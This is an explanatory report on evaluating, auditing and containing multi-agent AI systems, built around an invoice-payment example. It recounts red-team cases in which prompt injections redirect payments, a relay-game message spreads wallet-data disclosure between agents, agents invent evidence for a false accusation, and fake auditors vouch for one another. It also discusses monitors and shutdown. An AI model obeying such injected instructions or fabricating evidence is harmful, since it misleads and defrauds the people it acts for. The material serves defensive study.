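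The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. If the buyer cuts the connection and the payment agent no longer receives an amount, the agent will fail for lack of information, so a clerk should supply a correct message in place of the one removed. The model, instructions and tools should stay the same. The token budget should too, because a difference in results may simply reflect the extra computing available to three services working together. Because model outputs vary from run to run, the buyer should repeat each task several times in both conditions.

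Few published studies compare several agents with a single agent on the same task. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, 21 of which studied failures that a single agent could also have. Only six of those 21 also ran the task with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works against several agents, but not that it works better than it would against one.

Failures such as collusion have no single-agent version, so the comparison has to vary the relationship between agents. Of the 36 works that needed such a comparison, 12 made one. Some works studied both sorts of failure, so the two groups overlap. MESA, for example, removes or masks individual connections between agents. Twenty of the 44 works recorded the full execution, but only one of those explicitly reported which events depended on which others. Even that record would not prove what caused a failure, so Yang and colleagues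 recommend replaying the run with the suspected step changed.

In 42 of the 44 works, testers fixed the set of agents in advance, but only 18 works reported exactly how many agents took part.

### What an attack success rate counts

Thirteen of the audited works calculated an attack success rate, the most common security measure in the field, but they counted different events. For example, if the buyer attacks the four services of the invoice chain in 100 runs, with 20 hostile messages in each, the same records can yield four different rates.

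| Event counted as a success | Number of chances | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service obeys a hostile message | 2,000 messages | 100 | 5% |
| A service obeys at least one hostile message in a run | 400 (four services in each run) | 80 | 20% |
| At least one service obeys in a run | 100 runs | 64 | 64% |
| The fraudster gets paid | 100 runs | 12 | 12% |

A seller could truthfully report 5% and a critic 64%. The buyer probably cares most about the 12%, but that figure doesn't distinguish an attack the reader rejected from one that took over three services before the bank blocked it.

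The per-message success rate does not determine the share of runs with at least one success, because that share also depends on how the successes are distributed. Suppose 100 runs of 20 messages each produce 100 successes, a per-message rate of 5%. The per-run rate is 5% if all the successes fall in five runs, and 100% if one falls in each run. If every message has an independent 5% chance of success, a run has a 64% chance of at least one success.

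A design change can also lower the per-message attack success rate without making the system safer. If a new version passes along 40 hostile messages per run and each succeeds 2.5% of the time, half the previous rate, the chance of at least one success in a run is still 64%. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit, as in "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate, and stating exactly what counts as a success. A buyer comparing two products should ask for both rates and the number of hostile messages in each run.

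### How many runs are enough?

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the buyer can claim only that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the company pays 1,000 invoices a month, that still allows about one wrong payment a month. To support a claim of 0.01%, the buyer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take almost three weeks at one minute each, run one after another. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

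Fault injection can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the reader returns a wrong total on 3% of invoices. The buyer injects 300 wrong totals and none leads to a wrong payment, so fewer than about 1% of such errors should cause one. Multiplying 3% by 1% limits the rate of wrong payments from this cause to about 0.03%. Supporting that limit without fault injection would take 10,000 ordinary runs. This method works only if the injected errors resemble the reader's real ones and the 3% is accurate.

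These calculations also assume that the runs are independent and that later jobs resemble the test runs. Running 100 invoices 30 times each produces 3,000 runs. But if the invoice reader always fails on certain templates, the buyer has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Runs that share a supplier record are not independent either, because a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the next.

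An overall rate may also hide a weakness in a rare kind of job. If 1% of invoices are credit notes, a random sample of 3,000 invoices contains about 30. Even if the chain handles all 30 correctly, it could still fail on almost 10% of credit notes. The buyer should therefore test extra credit notes and report those results separately.

A change in the inputs or the model makes the old limit unreliable. If a provider replaces the reader's model after 2,900 successful runs, only the runs after the change are direct evidence about the new model. The buyer may not want to pay for another 3,000 runs after every update. It could instead require 300 successful runs before switching, which would rule out failure rates above about 1%, and have a clerk check more payments until the new version has a longer record.

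The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose invoices at random. Ordinary runs without a failure are therefore not evidence of security, and failed attacks are evidence only about attackers with similar skill and effort.

Finally, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on how reliably the judging program detects failures. If that program misses a fifth of wrong payments, 3,000 runs with no detected failures support a limit of about 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The buyer can estimate how many the program misses by adding known failures to the results it judges.

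### A simulated market

Larger trials can reveal problems that don't occur between two services. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers from agents representing businesses. The smaller version had 33 synthetic customers and 99 synthetic businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

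A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's benefit was this value minus the price paid, so an agent that bought the wrong meal left its customer worse off than if it had bought nothing. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of simple rules, such as choosing the cheapest business that sold the right items, and with the best possible set of purchases.

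They also replaced the market's search with a perfect one that gave each agent the three best matches. This separates mistakes in searching from mistakes in choosing, much like the clerk's correct message in the invoice chain. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, where the agents wrote their own queries, the stronger models still beat two of the three simple rules.

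When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better purchases.

Agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast businesses, but it was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference. This preference harms the customer only when a better offer arrives later. A test with one customer and one business could not have revealed it, because there would have been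 only one offer. A buyer whose orchestrator asks three document readers should check whether the orchestrator simply accepts the fastest answer.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses make false claims in their descriptions, and compared the results with those from honest descriptions of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the manipulation almost completely. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

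These models are now old, so the test method is more useful to a buyer than the rates. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which is enough to measure a large effect on hundreds of purchases but not to rule out a rare collapse of the whole market. Five runs without a collapse would still be consistent with a collapse rate of up to 45%. The agents and businesses in these experiments also did not learn from earlier sales.

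### A live network of agents

In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers attacked a live internal network of more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each agent represented a person. A timer activated the agents every few minutes to post in a forum, exchange messages or trade, and they had accumulated weeks of conversations by the time of the tests.

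In one test, an attacker used a message disguised as a relay game to tell one agent to reveal its owner's wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data. It then kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls that the victims' owners paid for, until the agents reached their action limits.

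In another test, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another. Forty-two agents left 299 comments on the post, and some invented supporting evidence. A third attack used three fake auditors who vouched for one another, so a cautious agent that tried to verify the first auditor's story asked the other two. Many agents complied, but some refused, and one objected that the auditors' agreement did not prove their authority.

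Microsoft Research says that none of these attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This is clearly true of the spread from agent to agent, but it may not be true of all the harm. An agent tested alone, without the relay game, might also reveal its owner's wallet data if a stranger asked for it directly. Microsoft Research reports no such comparison and no failure rates, so its cases show that these attacks are possible, but not how much the network contributed to the harm or how often the attacks would succeed. It calls for controlled benchmarks to measure both.

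The network also changed in response to the tests. After some attacks, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked. This is good for the network's owners but complicates testing, because agents facing a second round of the same attack have read about the first, so the two rounds are not independent. To compare two defences, a tester would have to save the state of the whole network, including every agent's memory, and restore it before each run.

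### Testing with members nobody knows yet

The Microsoft testers knew whose agents were on their network, but in an open network anyone can add a service at any time. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes an analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which a researcher named Riegler found that people had told many agents to scam or hack others.

A buyer can't test every combination of services that might join the system. A market of 300 businesses has almost 4.5 million possible combinations of three. Results from one network also may not carry over to another. According to Science News, votes and comments on Moltbook had no effect on the agents, whereas on Microsoft's network they helped spread a false accusation.

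Yang and colleagues recommend tests in which services run by different organisations join and leave during the test. Such a test covers how a service is admitted, what it may do and whether the others can fully remove it. In the invoice chain, the buyer could add a new supplier checker halfway through a run and remove it an hour later. The buyer would then confirm that the checker's tokens no longer work and look for records the checker wrote that later jobs still use.

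The buyer can also write its own stand-ins for unknown services. One might return plausible but wrong answers, another might reply after the deadline, and a third might register under ten names and vouch for itself. The test passes if the buyer's rules, such as never sending money to an unconfirmed account, hold whatever the stand-ins do. The buyer can then report how often the chain withstood each stand-in. It can't estimate a failure rate for the open network from those results, because it has no random sample of the services that will join.

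## Recording what happened and auditing it

Tests can't cover every service the chain will use or every invoice it will process, so the services must also record enough for the buyer to reconstruct a job after it goes wrong. Suppose an invoice lists 4,950 euros before a discount and 4,800 euros due. The reader returns 4,950, and the supplier receives 150 euros too much. The table shows what both sides of a hand-over should record, using the orchestrator's call to the reader as an example.

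| Question | Record | Entry for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Who called whom? | Both identities and the time | The orchestrator called the reader at 10:02 |
| For which user? | A reference number | Manager 731 |
| Under what authority? | Grant number and limits | Grant 88, to read one file |
| Which version? | Model, standing instructions and tools | Reader model 4.2, instructions of 3 May |
| What came in? | The complete input | The invoice and the request for the amount due |
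| What went out? | The answer, tool calls and errors | 4,950 euros, page 1 |
| What changed? | Money, files or memory, before and after | Nothing |

Many logs keep only the outputs, which makes the faulty step in a failed run harder to find. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked a model to identify the step at fault. The model was right 30% of the time with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% when it also lacked the description of the task and the system.

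### Three records of one wrong payment

A trace identifier is a random number that the orchestrator creates for each job and attaches to every request. Each service copies it into its own log and passes it on with any further request. Every call also gets its own number and records the number of the call that led to it. The web standards body W3C has a standard header for carrying these numbers. For the overpaid invoice, the joined logs look like this:

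| Call | Caused by | From → to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Manager → orchestrator | Request to pay the invoice |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator → reader | 4,950 euros |
| 3 | 1 | Orchestrator → checker | Supplier exists |
| 4 | 1 | Orchestrator → order database | No answer within ten seconds |
| 5 | 1 | Orchestrator → payment agent | Task completed |
| 6 | 5 | Payment agent → payment system | 4,950 euros paid |

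The buyer's log contains calls 1 to 5, and the bank's contains calls 5 and 6. The second column shows which call led to which, even if the two companies' clocks differ. If the payment agent drops the identifier, call 6 looks like an unrelated payment. Anyone can copy the identifier, so it doesn't prove who sent a request.

A provenance graph links each value to whatever it came from:

invoice, line "subtotal" → reader's total → payment order → payment of 4,950 euros

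No arrow runs from the checker's answer to the amount, so an investigator can rule out the checker as the source of the wrong figure. *CausalFlow* (2026) records such links while an agent runs. For example, it links a tool's response to the call that requested it, and a reasoning step to the observations it refers to. But software can record only what a language model received, not which part of it influenced the answer. A check that never ran also leaves no arrow, so the buyer should list the checks that each job requires and mark any that didn't run.

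In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the reader's provider later changes 4,950 to 4,800 in its log, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The provider could recompute all of these hashes, so it should send its latest hash to the buyer and the bank every evening. A rewritten log would then not match the hashes they kept. With a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, an auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes.

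None of this stops a provider from writing a false entry or omitting a true one. But if both sides log a hash of every message, the reader's provider can't record an answer of 4,800 without contradicting the buyer's log, unless the two companies agree on the same false record.

### Why a complete trace does not show the cause

All six entries can be true without establishing what caused the overpayment. The payment system moved the money, but it followed a valid order. The reader returned the wrong total. The orchestrator normally compares that total with the purchase order, but the database didn't respond and the orchestrator went ahead without the check. The trace shows the order of events, but establishing a cause requires knowing what would have happened if one of them had been different.

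In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use this idea to define a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

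*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best later results for finding the step at fault in the same failures. Its method maps which step used which information, traces how errors spread and looks for loops in which agents make no progress. It picks up to four steps that may be at fault, and a model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The table compares results when the model isn't given the task's correct answer.

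| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is real progress, but the method still identifies the wrong step in at least half of the cases. On the hand-built system, it found the right step in only two more of the 58 logs than the previous best method. On the generated systems, three other methods were slightly better at finding the right agent, and the best of them did so in 68.8% of cases.

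High scores on other benchmarks may overstate how well models find errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier on runs in which researchers had planted an error. The classifier read one step at a time, so it couldn't check a step against the rest of the run, yet it found 95–100% of the errors in two agent systems. Larger models trained on one system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error, because the models had learned where the text stopped.

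In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 67–96% of the time in their tests. Only 66 of the 596 failed customer-service runs they checked contained an action that had put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. The buyer can therefore expect some failures to have no single step at fault.

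Attribution tools are more useful for finding patterns. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in the hand-built system. A buyer could use such a tool to decide which service to examine first, but shouldn't bill a provider 150 euros based on its output.

### Replaying the job with one message changed

The buyer can test a suspected cause directly with a replay, which means restoring the system to its state just before the suspect message, changing that message and letting the job continue. As with any comparison of runs, the buyer has to repeat this several times and replay the original message as a control.

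In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office by replacing one action in each run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its own action. The control matters because when Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a diagnosis tool would have got credit for those recoveries.

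In one run, an agent had paid a customer's late-delivery refunds but sent an inadequate email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed the refund just before the email. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with two of five with the refund unchanged.

The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Diagnosing failures well also didn't guarantee that a model could prevent them. GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse when it had to intervene during the same runs, without knowing that they would fail.

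For the overpaid invoice, the buyer has two suspects and can replay all four combinations. Suppose the results are the same every time:

| | Order database doesn't answer | Order database answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader returns 4,950 | Wrong payment | Orchestrator stops the payment |
| Reader returns 4,800 | Right payment | Right payment |

Correcting either fault prevents the wrong payment. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the reader is to blame because its error came first. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if it was responsible for catching the error and failed to, which here means the orchestrator. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over all combinations of steps and would split the blame equally. The contract has to specify which rule applies, because the replays show only what each correction would have changed.

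Shah also warns that having a model redo an early decision changes every random choice after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah proposes looking for the latest step at which redoing the decision still changes the outcome, but tested this only on artificial examples with known causes and left out tools with real side effects. A replay of the invoice job must use a test account, or it will pay the supplier again.

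Replaying a job across companies is harder. The buyer can rerun its own orchestrator and feed it the bank's recorded answers, but only until the orchestrator sends a request that the bank never received. To continue past that point, the buyer needs the bank's test environment and the model version that handled the original job. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for conversations, changing one of a model's replies but keeping the user's original later messages, so the result depends on messages that a real user might not have sent after the changed reply.

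### Carrying out an audit

A replay explains one payment, while an audit checks whether the controls worked over a period. For the invoice chain it could proceed as follows:

1. **Scope.** The companies and the auditor agree on the question, the period and the rules. For example, did every payment from January to June match its invoice and its permission?
2. **Access.** The auditor gets the contracts, read-only logs, deployment records and a test environment from each company. The contracts need to grant this in advance, because a provider has little reason to agree after a dispute starts.
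3. **Sampling.** The auditor draws 300 payments at random from the bank statement and follows each back to its invoice. A sample from the orchestrator's log could never include a payment that the log omits. The auditor adds every payment to a new account and every job with a skipped check, and reports these separately.
4. **Control tests.** In the test environment, the auditor tries to exceed the limit, reuse a grant number, use a revoked token and pay while the order database is down. The auditor also alters a copy of the log to see whether the hashes expose it.
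5. **Findings.** Each finding states the rule, the evidence, the number of cases and the likely cause. One might be that the orchestrator skipped the comparison on 40 of 6,000 jobs and overpaid on one of them.
6. **Follow-up.** After the repair, the auditor repeats the failed test and samples new payments. A provider's statement that it has fixed the fault isn't enough.

The scope also determines the kind of audit. An audit of a model measures how it behaves on chosen inputs. An audit of a service also covers its instructions, tools, permissions, updates and logs. An audit of the chain adds the hand-overs between services and checks whether the right account received the right amount. Even a careful auditor can miss the explanation for what happened if they have access to only one company.

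| Company that admits the auditor | What the auditor finds | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's provider | The reader is right on 97% of invoices, as promised | The orchestrator paid without comparing the total |
| Buyer | The reader returned a wrong total, and the orchestrator skipped the comparison | The provider had changed the reader's model the day before |
| Bank | The order, permission and account were valid | The amount due was 4,800 euros |

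The first and third auditors could both give a clean report on a chain that overpaid the supplier.

### What developers disclose and how they record it

Public information cannot replace such access. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with their developers.

| Information or feature | Agents out of 30 |
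|---|---|
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Only summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

Missing information doesn't prove that a developer has no logs or tests, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. But a buyer can't rely on evidence it can't obtain. Staufer and colleagues also describe a problem that contracts between two companies may not solve. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform, HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agent, and the business can't inspect the underlying model.

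Companies that share their logs may still use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, is developing common names for what AI systems' logs record. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the requested model. Other conventions cover agents' steps and calls through MCP.

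These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the earlier changes, including the replacement of `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing tools that use version 1.36 or older should not switch by default. Two services can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and use different field names, so an auditor who searches for only one name will miss some of the calls. The buyer should specify a version in each contract and require the grant number and exact model version in every record.

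### Privacy, trade secrets and the danger of one store

A full record of the invoice job contains the manager's activity, the supplier's bank details, the buyer's prices and possibly the provider's secret instructions. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, but has set no deadlines.

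Putting every company's records in one store would make investigations quick. It would also let a thief take all the records at once, much as the tokens Drift stored gave attackers access to hundreds of customers' accounts. The operator of the store could study its competitors' prices, and one faulty deletion could destroy all the evidence. Keeping only outputs would be safer, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that investigators would then find the faulty step much less often.

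A better compromise is for each company to keep its own full records and share only trace identifiers, times and hashes. A plain hash doesn't hide a short value, such as a payment amount. There are only 500,000 possible amounts up to 5,000 euros, counted to the cent, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the companies should combine the value with a long random number before hashing, and share that number only with each other and the auditor.

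This also makes deletion possible. If a company has to erase personal data, it can delete the record and its random number and leave the hash in the log. The log still passes its check, but nobody can use that entry to investigate the payment. The companies therefore need to agree on how long to keep the content. Three months is too short if the buyer's accountants reconcile some accounts only once a year.

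Access can also be limited. A clerk investigating the 150 euros needs the invoice and the six calls, not every prompt sent that day. The system should log each time someone views the full content, because investigators can misuse what they see.

### Auditing a chain that nobody may see whole

Suppose the bank isn't allowed to show its records to the buyer, and the reader's provider won't show its instructions to either of them. Each company could give access to its own auditor, while a lead auditor sees only hashes and signed answers.

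All the companies send the lead auditor the latest hash of their logs before the lead auditor draws 300 payments at random, so nobody can alter the chosen records unnoticed. Each company then shows those records to its own auditor. The reader's auditor confirms which model version ran, the buyer's auditor confirms that the orchestrator compared the total with the purchase order, and the bank's auditor confirms that the payment stayed within the permission. The lead auditor then checks that the hashes on both sides of each hand-over match. If 1% of the payments have altered or missing records, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

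When a rule is exact, cryptography can replace some of the trust in the local auditors. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank could prove that the amount it paid was within the permitted limit without revealing either number. Such a proof cannot show that 4,800 was the right reading of a smudged invoice unless someone has first looked at it and established the correct amount.

The lead auditor should start from the conditions for a correct payment and assign each one to a local auditor who can see the evidence for it. If local auditors check only what their own company promised, every check can pass without anyone having checked who owns the supplier's account. If no company has evidence of who owns the account, the lead auditor should report that condition as unverified, even if all the hashes match.

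## Stopping, repairing and reporting an incident across organisations

An audit can take months, but a buyer who finds that payments are going to a fraudster has to act before it knows the cause. Suppose the orchestrator stored a false bank account for a supplier on 3 March, and on 20 March the supplier calls to ask where its money is. By then the bank has paid three invoices to the false account, and a fourth payment, of 4,800 euros, is waiting in the bank's queue. The buyer should work in this order:

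1. Stop new actions. The bank holds the queued payment and accepts no more orders from the orchestrator.
2. Revoke authority. The authorisation server cancels the payment agent's tokens and every token derived from them.
3. Find every copy of the false account in records, memories, scheduled payments and running agents.
4. Reverse as much as possible, starting with the three payments.
5. Verify that the records are right and that the same invoice would no longer lead to a wrong payment.
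6. Restart, at first with a clerk approving every payment.
7. Notify everyone affected, with a full account of what happened.

The full incident report comes last because it depends on the other steps, but the first warnings should go out immediately. The buyer should call its bank within minutes, because the fraudster's bank can freeze only money that is still in the account. The buyer should also copy the logs and memories before repairing anything, because cleaning them removes the evidence of how the false account details got there.

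### Stopping everything or isolating one service

Many companies have no automatic way to stop an agent. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a survey from January in which the Cloud Security Alliance questioned 418 people who work in IT and security. When an agent acts outside its assigned job, only 11% of them have it blocked automatically, while 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% just log it. An agent that pays a supplier twice uses a valid login, so security software detects nothing unusual.

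A full stop prevents the most harm but also holds up every honest payment. Suppose the buyer pays 50 invoices a day, worth 240,000 euros in total, and stopping everything costs 500 euros a day more than switching off only the document reader. The buyer suspects the reader, but there is a 20% chance that the fault lies elsewhere, in which case 3% of the money would continue to go astray. The expected loss from isolating only the reader is

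0.20 × 0.03 × 240,000 = 1,440 euros a day

so stopping everything is cheaper. Once the buyer has ruled out enough other causes to bring the 20% below about 7%, it can resume the other services. This calculation doesn't suit harm that money can't repair, such as a leak of medical records, where a much smaller chance justifies a full stop.

Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work through such choices before an incident. He recommends a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

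Isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it can keep acting through other tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem and discussed containing agents by restricting their permissions instead. In the invoice chain, the bank could refuse every payment to the false account, whichever agent orders it. This would stop the fraud without delaying payments to other suppliers, but it would not block payments to false accounts the buyer has not yet found.

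After telling an agent to stop, a company also needs to check that it has. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which a company orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have no access left and have stopped acting. The drill has to include agents working as a team. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so stopping any one of them would have achieved little. For the invoice chain, the buyer can give the order in the middle of a test job, then test whether each token still works and watch the bank's log for late requests from a subagent.

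Revoked tokens can keep working where services check them offline. NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) acknowledge this limit, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The bank should therefore also block the payments directly.

### Preventing a second payment

Like a time-out, a sudden stop can leave the orchestrator not knowing whether the bank has paid. The unique payment number, which is a request identifier, makes it safe to ask again if the bank handles it as follows:

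1. The bank tries to enter the number in a table that accepts each number only once.
2. If the entry succeeds, the bank adds the payment to its outgoing queue in the same database transaction. A crash then leaves both entries or neither.
3. If the number is already in the table, the bank compares the two requests. It returns the stored result if they match and an error if they differ.

The payment's number could combine the supplier's registration number and the invoice number. If it also included the bank account, any change of account would produce a new number, and the bank might pay the same invoice twice. If the account is left out, the correct payment after a payment to the fraudster has the same number but a different account, so the bank returns an error. A clerk therefore needs to be able to issue a new number for the correction, linked to the old one, and no agent should be able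 to do this.

The bank also has to keep the numbers long enough. If it deletes them after 30 days, a request that has sat in a queue for 31 days could cause a second payment.

### Undoing steps that have already taken effect

Request identifiers prevent duplicates, but they don't bring back money that has gone to the wrong account. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a way to undo long database jobs. Running such a job as a single transaction can lock data that other jobs need until it ends. They divided the job into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and paired each one that might need undoing with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the job fails after step j, the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order:

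T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating step makes a new change that offsets the old one, as a refund does. It doesn't restore the earlier state, because other jobs may already have used the result of the old change. The table shows how this applies to the false account.

| Step | Compensating step | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve 4,800 euros in the budget | Release the reservation | Purchases that the buyer turned down in the meantime |
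| Save the new account in the supplier record | Restore the old account and mark the new one as false | Payments already based on the false record |
| Pay the invoice | Ask the bank to recall the money | The loss, if the fraudster has withdrawn the money |
| Tell the supplier that the money is on its way | Send a correction | Anything the supplier did in reliance on the first message |

The compensating steps run from the bottom of the table to the top. If the recall fails, the orchestrator should stop and call a clerk, because releasing the budget would hide a loss of 4,800 euros. A recall request can also get lost, so it needs its own request identifier.

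Some actions have no compensating step. Once the buyer has sent a confidential invoice to the wrong company, it can ask the company to delete the file, but anyone who has read it will still know the prices. Designers should put such actions as late in the job as possible, after all the checks.

Sagas work less well for agents than for fixed programs, because an agent may choose a step that has no compensating step. For every tool that changes something, the buyer can require either a compensating step or a clerk's approval.

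Researchers have begun to test these ideas on AI agents. Chang and Geng (2025) built SagaLLM, which combines sagas with separate agents that check each result, and tried it on planning problems with unexpected disruptions. It did better than language models working alone, which often broke interdependent constraints or failed to recover. STRATUS (2025), a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud software, undoes its own changes if they make things worse, then tries again. Its success rate on repair tasks in two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. But STRATUS relies on being able to undo its actions faithfully, which isn't possible with a bank transfer. Neither test involved money or separate companies.

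### What containment leaves behind

Yang and colleagues stress in their survey that "containment is not recovery", and they found that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

In the invoice chain, the false account may remain in the supplier record, the orchestrator's summary of past jobs and a payment scheduled for next month. A subagent created on 10 March can also write the false account back into the cleaned record if it is still running with its own copy. Shutting down an agent doesn't change any password it passed to another service.

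Yang and colleagues describe recovery as finding everything that resulted from the fault, revoking inherited authority, repairing the stored data, and verifying that the protection works again. The buyer can start from the false account and follow the provenance graph forward to every value derived from it. A search for the account number would miss a summary that says "the supplier has moved to a bank in Lisbon". Yang and colleagues say that how to revoke authority that has already spread is an open problem.

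If the false account has five copies and the buyer has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, there is a 23% chance that the buyer misses at least one. The bank should therefore keep blocking payments to the false account after the repair, because an attempted payment would show that a copy has survived.

Restoring a backup from 2 March would remove the false account from the supplier record, but also 18 days of valid changes. The buyer would have to put those back one at a time, checking each against its source.

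### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with AI agents. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's current term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

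| Stage | Practices | Possible use in the invoice chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | The payment agent can contact only the bank, and the staff rehearse a full stop |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | A fake supplier record triggers an alarm if any agent uses it, and no agent can edit the alarm's log |
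| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | The buyer saves the logs, including refused payments, and pauses similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | The buyer checks that the new controls would have stopped the false payment |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | The buyer warns the supplier and the bank, then reports to the authorities |

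Shutdown policies should cover monitor failures as well as agent misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If a monitor fails, payments should stop even if no agent has done anything wrong, as they should when a checker fails.

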